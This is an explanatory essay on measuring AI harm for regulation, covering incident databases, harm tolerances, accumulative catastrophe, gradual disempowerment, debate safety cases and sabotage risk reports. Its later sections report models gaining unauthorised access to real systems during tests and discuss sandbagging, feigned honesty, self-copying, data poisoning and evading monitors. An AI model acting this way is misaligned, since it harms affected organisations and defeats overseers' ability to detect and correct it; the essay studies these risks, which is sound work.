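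If AI law had a "single incident" rule, 1.2 million frauds that exploited the same weakness would count as one loss of $1.2 billion. The cause would be hard to define. If it is enough that a language model wrote the message, almost every AI fraud in the world becomes part of one catastrophe. If the model and the weakness must be identical, frauds committed after the developer's next update count as a new incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of root cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window, but these still leave room for argument.

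The cause was obvious in the Grok case because one company had offered one feature with too few restrictions. The cause is much less obvious when psychological harm involves several chatbots. Each developer sees only its own users, so a person who moves between three products looks like three people with a minor problem. Sharing data would help, but not always. Gomez and colleagues think even complete records from every AI developer would not have revealed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

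### A tolerance for harms that never stop

Psychological harm from chatbots is a *standing condition*, meaning a continuing harm across a large population with no single event that marks its start or end. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress describe one such population. Reporting rules built around events handle this kind of harm badly. Counting it as an incident would trigger constant alerts that people stop paying attention to, but if it isn't counted, nobody has to report it, even though it is one of the largest harms.

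Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators borrow from finance. Payment firms expect some fraud and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. AI developers would first agree on what to count, since OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ. They would then measure it continuously, instead of in occasional studies, and report any sudden spike, sustained rise or breach of a fixed limit.

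Grok's images would have been an easy case. Grok produced 6,700 an hour, so it would have reached a limit of 1,000 a day in nine minutes, and X took more than a week to restrict the feature.

Slow changes are harder to catch. If a company reports only when a harm is 20% more common than in the previous quarter, a harm that grows by 5% every quarter never triggers a report, yet it doubles in about three and a half years. A rule based on change also permits whatever level of harm existed when measurement began. Regulators therefore need a fixed limit as well as an alarm for sudden rises, and to set that limit they must decide how much harm is acceptable.

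Small companies would also have more trouble telling a real increase in harm from chance. Suppose 10 in every million users normally suffer some harm each week, and the tolerance is 12. A service with 100 million users would average 1,000 cases a week, and chance alone would practically never push that above 1,200. A service with one million users would average ten, and would see more than 12 about one week in five even if the underlying rate stayed the same. The smaller service would have to average over a longer period or pool its data with others.

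The Bank of England lets firms set their own tolerances, but a bank loses money when its systems fail, so it has its own reason to be strict. A chatbot company may earn more from users who depend on its product, so a regulator is better placed to set its limit, after hearing from users and clinicians as well as developers.

The developer will still hold the data. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting mainly because developers can see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. A voluntary system would also penalise honesty, because a company with a better detector would find more cases and appear worse than a competitor that barely checks. Outside auditors could reduce this problem by running the same detector on random samples of every company's data, with strict protection for private conversations.

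New York may already have some of the necessary powers. Its regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. But the act deals with catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a standing condition.

### What incident records can show

Outsiders lack access to developers' data, so they rely mainly on public incident records. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected reports since November 2020. By October 2025 it had more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year, according to Hoffmann's study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

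Hoffmann studied more than 200 of these incidents in depth to find out how AI leads to harm, then checked the resulting categories against a random sample of 200. There are six mechanisms. Three are intentional:

- *harm by design*, such as apps made to undress people in photographs
- *misuse*, such as faking a celebrity's voice with an ordinary speech tool
- *attacks on AI systems*

The other three are unintentional:

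- *AI failures*, such as errors and bias
- *failures of human oversight*
- *integration harm*, an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting

Someone planning a release can go through the six mechanisms the way a chemical engineer goes through guidewords such as "more" and "less". The records also prove that certain events are possible, which is useful when a developer claims they aren't.

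They are much less useful for estimating how often harm happens. If N is the exposure, p the harm rate per use, r the share of harms that reach the database and g the average number of harms in each record, then

number of records = N × p × r / g.

A researcher needs the other three quantities to work out p, and usually has none of them. Suppose two chatbots each have ten records, but one has a million users and the other has 500 million. The rate per user could be 500 times higher for the smaller one, or about the same if journalists rarely write about small products.

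The number of harms per record varies just as widely. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers all 3 million images. A second entry, *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), covers the same affair. A count of entries would therefore give Grok's images twice the weight of a single near miss. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents, and Gomez and colleagues cite it as evidence that harms of this kind are persistently hard to index.

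Hoffmann acknowledges these limits. The database depends on journalism, so it overrepresents striking cases. It also leaves out harms that rarely appear as separate events, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. A rise in records could mean more harm, more AI use or more reporters.

Official statistics may not solve the problem. California's emergency office will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York's regulator will do so from 2028, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither state's law requires developers to report how many people used the models. The driverless-car comparisons were possible because Waymo published its mileage and a federal regulator required crash reports.

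### Years without a catastrophe

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many recorded incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. This is a fair objection to laws that cover only the largest models, if the aim is to reduce the kinds of harm now in the database. But the correlation is a poor guide to one-shot harms, because the worst of them would come from abilities that earlier systems did not have.

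The absence of a past catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI has been in wide use for four years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year, which corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one next year. The actual risk may be lower, but the clean record alone can't exclude one this high. Supporting a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without one, with the same models and users throughout.

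Counting uses instead of years makes the record look better, but the evidence is no stronger. After a trillion uses with no catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is three in a trillion per use. A risk that high would still produce an average of three catastrophes over the next trillion uses, or nine if use triples.

Near misses can provide more information because there are more of them. If developers recorded 20 a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected rate would be one catastrophe every 50 years. Experts could dispute the one in 1,000 estimate, but they would be arguing about real events. Aviation authorities have to investigate near misses and do so without assigning blame, which encourages crews to report them.

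Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires reports of near misses. Under the EU code, a developer may have to revise its assessment of a model after a near miss, but incident reports include near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

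## Small errors that add up to a catastrophe

Near misses give little warning of a catastrophe that builds up from many minor harms. Each harm may be tolerable, and people may repair most of them, yet the total can still become more than a society can recover from. A regulator with one target for cumulative harm and another for one-shot harm could miss such a catastrophe, because each event meets the first target when judged alone and none is large enough to count under the second.

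### Decisive and cumulative paths to collapse

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. People who write about AI usually picture it as a sudden event. Kasirzadeh calls this view the "decisive" hypothesis and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". In the best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

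Kasirzadeh's alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions, such as propaganda, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, that weaken systems that depend on one another. For instance, voters who no longer trust the news may reject an election result, and a government whose authority is in dispute may be slow to rescue a failing bank. Once these systems are fragile enough, a modest shock, which may have nothing to do with AI, spreads from one to the next and causes an irreversible collapse.

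A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let x be the share of its resilience that a society has lost, and let each disruption remove one more percentage point. Healthy institutions repair half of the loss each year, but damaged ones work more slowly, so the yearly repair is 0.5x(1 − x). With D disruptions a year,

yearly change in x = 0.01D − 0.5x(1 − x).

The loss levels off when the two terms are equal. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, repair can't keep up with more than 12.5 disruptions a year.

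| Disruptions a year | Loss at which society settles | Point of no return | Sudden extra loss that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 89% | 77 points |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 45 points |
| 12 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 13 | It never settles | None | None needed |

Increasing disruptions from 10 to 12 a year, a rise of only 20%, more than halves the largest shock that society can survive. At 13 a year, collapse is inevitable but slow. The loss takes about 31 years to grow from 40% to 60%, and at its slowest it grows by half a percentage point a year. Anyone measuring it during that time might conclude that it had levelled off.

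A limit for each developer might not prevent small errors from adding up to a catastrophe. If ten developers each caused 1.3 disruptions a year, any one of them alone would leave society with a loss of under 3%, but together they would cause more damage than it can repair.

Ord's definition seems to exclude such a process because nothing decisive happens until the end. This is partly a dispute about words. A 20-point shock is decisive for the society with 12 disruptions a year, but the society with five would recover from it. Preventing the earlier disruptions would therefore avert the collapse just as effectively as preventing the shock.

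The hypothesis is harder to defend against the criticism that it is vague. Almost any social problem could contribute to a collapse, and there is no agreed way to measure resilience. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could set critical thresholds using risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and continued monitoring, but leaves setting them to other work. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for interactions between harms, but regulators can't yet use it to judge how close a society is to collapse.

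### Losing influence without a collapse

Societies may not recover from accumulated AI harms as they did from wars, epidemics and industrialisation, because those recoveries depended on institutions that needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this need. Companies depend on workers and customers, governments on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture on human writers and audiences. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no vote. If AI does more of the work at lower cost, competition pushes each institution to rely on people less, and people then have less power to object.

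The loss can spread between institutions. A company that earns most of its income from AI can spend some of it lobbying for favourable laws, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to resist. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control even though no AI system ever tried to take it. This could happen without the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. The economy could grow throughout, so ordinary measures of success might look excellent. The argument is about people in general, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment of individual users in conversations with Claude.

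Making each AI system obey its user doesn't solve the problem. AI systems could help people protect their interests, for example by explaining proposed laws or negotiating on their behalf, but companies and governments would have such systems too. A system that faithfully serves a company will help replace its staff if the company asks.

People without jobs might also live on investments and public payments. This is possible, since democracies already support millions of pensioners. But those pensions come from economies that still need workers, and voters might not be able to defend such payments if hardly anyone's work mattered. The argument that gradual disempowerment will happen is weakest where legal rights have survived a loss of economic power, and strongest where people can already no longer run an institution without AI.

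### A safety argument that allows some errors

Buhl and colleagues consider a narrower version of the problem, in which all the errors come from one system. Their hypothetical research agent runs in an isolated datacentre and does in 12 hours what would take people one or two weeks. It is slightly better at research than its developers, who can't reliably judge its work unaided, so they train it through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and human judgement, or a model imitating it, settles part of the dispute. In Buhl and colleagues' version, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. Training rewards the winner, so if honesty is the best strategy for both sides, the agent should become mostly honest.

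A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both systems close to their best possible strategies.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases, ε′.
3. The error rate in use stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Continued training supports the third claim. Debate evaluates every action during use, and developers retrain the agent after every k actions. If new kinds of tasks cause new errors, the agent faces the same pressure to correct them as it did before release.

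The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues extend Christiano's bound on the total loss over T decisions, where ρ is the most that one decision can lose, to a training objective that is only mostly right:

total loss = O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's. The second grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per decision may stay around ρε′ instead of shrinking towards zero. Developers can tolerate this only if ρ is small.

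As an extra check on the agent's final paper, developers run n debates about whether it is accurate and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate missed a false paper 10% of the time, independently of the others, a false paper would pass five debates once in 100,000 times. But if 1% of false papers exploited a bias that all the judges shared, at least 1% would pass however many debates the developers ran. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training, and worry mainly about systematic ones.

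They don't think current techniques are good enough to make the whole argument strong. An agent might avoid good strategies during training so that developers don't reinforce them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. It might also write a paper in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is misleading.

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough for disaster. The third claim fails too, because retraining happens after an error and can't prevent the first disastrous one, and an agent that only pretended to be honest could wait for a good opportunity to cause it. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any. This could stop an error only if the debate exposed it.

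### One hundred bad actions in a million

Buhl and colleagues use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose Z is 100 and the agent takes n = 1,000,000 actions. If each action has a probability ε of being bad and errors are independent, the number of bad actions is usually close to nε.

| Average error rate, ε | Expected bad actions | Chance of 100 or more |
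|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 51% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 1.7% |
| 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 3 in 10 billion |

An average error rate of 10⁻⁴ is far too high, but half that rate is extremely safe when errors are independent, because a run is then very unlikely to have 50 more errors than average by chance.

Errors with a shared cause are much more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose a run has a million actions, one of which is bad on average, and 100 bad actions in one run would cause a disaster. If errors are independent, there is practically no chance of that. But if they come from a flaw that appears in one run in 100 and causes 100 bad actions each time, the average is still one per run, and the chance of disaster is 1%.

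Without assuming independence, a developer can still use a simple upper limit. Every disaster involves at least Z bad actions, so if disasters happen with probability δ, the average number of bad actions per run must be at least δZ. Therefore

δ ≤ nε/Z, and any ε up to δZ/n is low enough.

To keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000 in this case, the developer needs an average error rate of 10⁻⁸, which is 6,700 times stricter than the table's figure for independent errors. A zero-failure test would need about 300 million trials instead of 45,000. The 10⁻⁸ rate is still 100 times looser than the 10⁻¹⁰ that would be permitted for a one-shot harm, where a single bad action is enough to cause disaster.

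Even the stricter limit applies to the error rate in real use, and a model that chooses when to misbehave may have a much lower rate in tests. It could also keep a good long-run average. If it makes no errors in a million actions and then takes 100 bad ones in the next million, enough to cause the disaster, its average over both runs is still 5 × 10⁻⁵, the safest rate in the table.

Buhl and colleagues account for deliberate errors by assuming that each error does as much damage as possible and that the agent may concentrate its errors where the judges can't catch them. Their argument therefore depends on limiting the number of actions in each run and resetting the datacentre afterwards. If the agent could leave something behind for the next run, or if copies of the same model could coordinate without communicating, bad actions from different runs could add up to Z. Frequent retraining also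 helps with errors that debate can recognise. An agent retrained every 50 actions could take at most 50 such bad actions before the first correction. Retraining doesn't correct errors that the judges mistake for good work, and may reward them.

### Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe

AI companies already use models for much of their own research, so this kind of sabotage is also a practical concern. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that certain AI systems won't commit sabotage that permanently and significantly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. This applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of some independent action and deception.

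The harm here is an increase in the probability of a catastrophe, which is difficult to detect. If a model altered safety research in a way that raised the chance of a later catastrophe from 1% to 2%, there would be no victims to count, and even after a catastrophe nobody could be sure that the sabotage had caused it. Anthropic notes that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Researchers who find a falsified result can repeat the experiment, but if they miss it, they may train the next model on it.

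The policy allows a simple argument while a model is too weak to do serious damage. As models improve, Anthropic expects developers to need restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model could sabotage work unnoticed, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report applies this to Mythos 5 and to Model 2, a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz, it considers eight pathways to catastrophe. They include deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data for later models, and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. The report divides the risk from these pathways into three kinds of misalignment: those already known, unknown ones that affect a wide range of situations, and unknown ones that appear only in particular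 contexts. For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Several of the estimates depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without being noticed. If that claim is true, finding no dangerous plot, as Anthropic reports, is good evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

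In an example with invented numbers, the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If it is true, a dangerous hidden tendency has a 1% chance of existing and a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, for a risk of 1 in 2,000. If it is false, those chances are 20% and 80%, and the risk is 16%. The overall risk is about 1 in 120, and 94% of it comes from the unlikely case in which the claim is false. Simply assuming the claim is true would understate the risk about 17-fold.

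Anthropic also argues that a model would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch it at least once. If monitors had a 20% chance of catching each of 20 attempts, they would catch at least one about 99% of the time. But this again assumes that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If the monitors can't detect the kind of sabotage the model is using, they will miss all 20 attempts. Mowshowitz doubts that the monitoring would work as intended, because Anthropic failed to notice for months that some of its models had broken into real websites during tests.

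The risk model also excludes honest mistakes and careless work. Mowshowitz objects that a model can corrupt safety research or later training without intending harm. This omission matters especially for small errors, because a hundred careless mistakes in the same safety evaluation could mislead researchers as badly as a deliberate plot. The debate argument is broader because it includes every wrong answer, whatever the motive.

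### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) put the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe through sabotage at "very low, but not completely negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but finds several of the arguments weak.

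Several incidents involving Claude models happened during tests of hacking ability, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

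Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Neither fault amounts to a long-term plan to sabotage the company, but the incidents weaken the assumption that someone would quickly notice a model doing serious harm.

They also show that an average can mislead. Anthropic found the first three cases in about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it believed Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of activities and found only the same four cases of that severity, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of those transcripts came from other settings. All four cases came from tests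 built by the same outside partner, so fixing that partner's configuration may do more good than slightly improving the model's average behaviour.

An outside review can reduce such blind spots only if the reviewers have evidence of their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could look for gaps in its reasoning but couldn't search the transcripts for incidents Anthropic had missed. They expected to work under different terms in future.

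### What to measure besides the error rate

The number of uncorrected errors is often a more useful measure than the error rate, because errors accumulate until someone finds them. If an agent makes one error a day and engineers take seven months to repair each one, about 210 are uncorrected at any time, which is more than the 100 needed for disaster in the earlier example. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. A developer can estimate this delay by planting harmless errors and recording how long staff take to find them, although a saboteur may hide errors better.

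Developers also need to know whether their safeguards miss the same errors. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of planted errors. If their mistakes are independent, about 1% of the errors will get past both. If 8% get past both, the second monitor adds little, and the developer would do better to replace it with one that works differently than to add a third of the same kind.

The distance from a point of no return is the hardest of these quantities to measure. For a research agent, experts can try to identify the smallest set of bad actions that would ruin a project, though they may miss an easier way to ruin it. An institution such as a bank or tax office could switch off its AI systems for a day and measure how much of the work its staff can still do. If that share falls from 80% to 30% over five years, the institution is losing its ability to turn back, even if its AI makes fewer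 mistakes every year.

Any such measurement also needs a baseline for judging the loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, reject two common choices. Comparing an AI with the best possible one makes even a helpful system look bad. Comparing it with the worst possible one assumes malice, while people usually fear that an AI will cause a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing the wrong goal.

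They use two other reference points. The *baseline value*, V₀, is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In a building game such as Minecraft, it would be roughly the value of a random arrangement of blocks in place of a town that players had built. If V is the value with the AI, the degree of catastrophe can be written as

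(V₀ − V) / (V₀ − V⊥).

A robot that breaks a vase scores just above zero. An AI that undoes everything people have achieved scores 1.

This baseline suits gradual harm because it doesn't shift as conditions get worse. Suppose a society's wellbeing falls by 2% a year after it adopts AI, when it would otherwise have risen by 1%. The loss always looks small compared with the previous year, but after 30 years wellbeing is 45% below its starting level and 60% below what it would have been without AI. If the orthogonal value is close to zero, AI has undone about 60% of what people would have had. Nobody can observe the society without AI, so researchers would have to estimate the baseline, perhaps by comparing regions or industries that adopt AI at different times.

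Marklund and colleagues define performance as an expected value, which can hide a small chance of disaster. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an AI with a 99% chance of raising the value to 110 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0 has an expected value of 108.9. This is above the baseline, so the definition classes its performance as neither harmful nor catastrophic. A regulator could still use the scale, but would have to apply it to each possible outcome and separately limit the probability of the worst ones.
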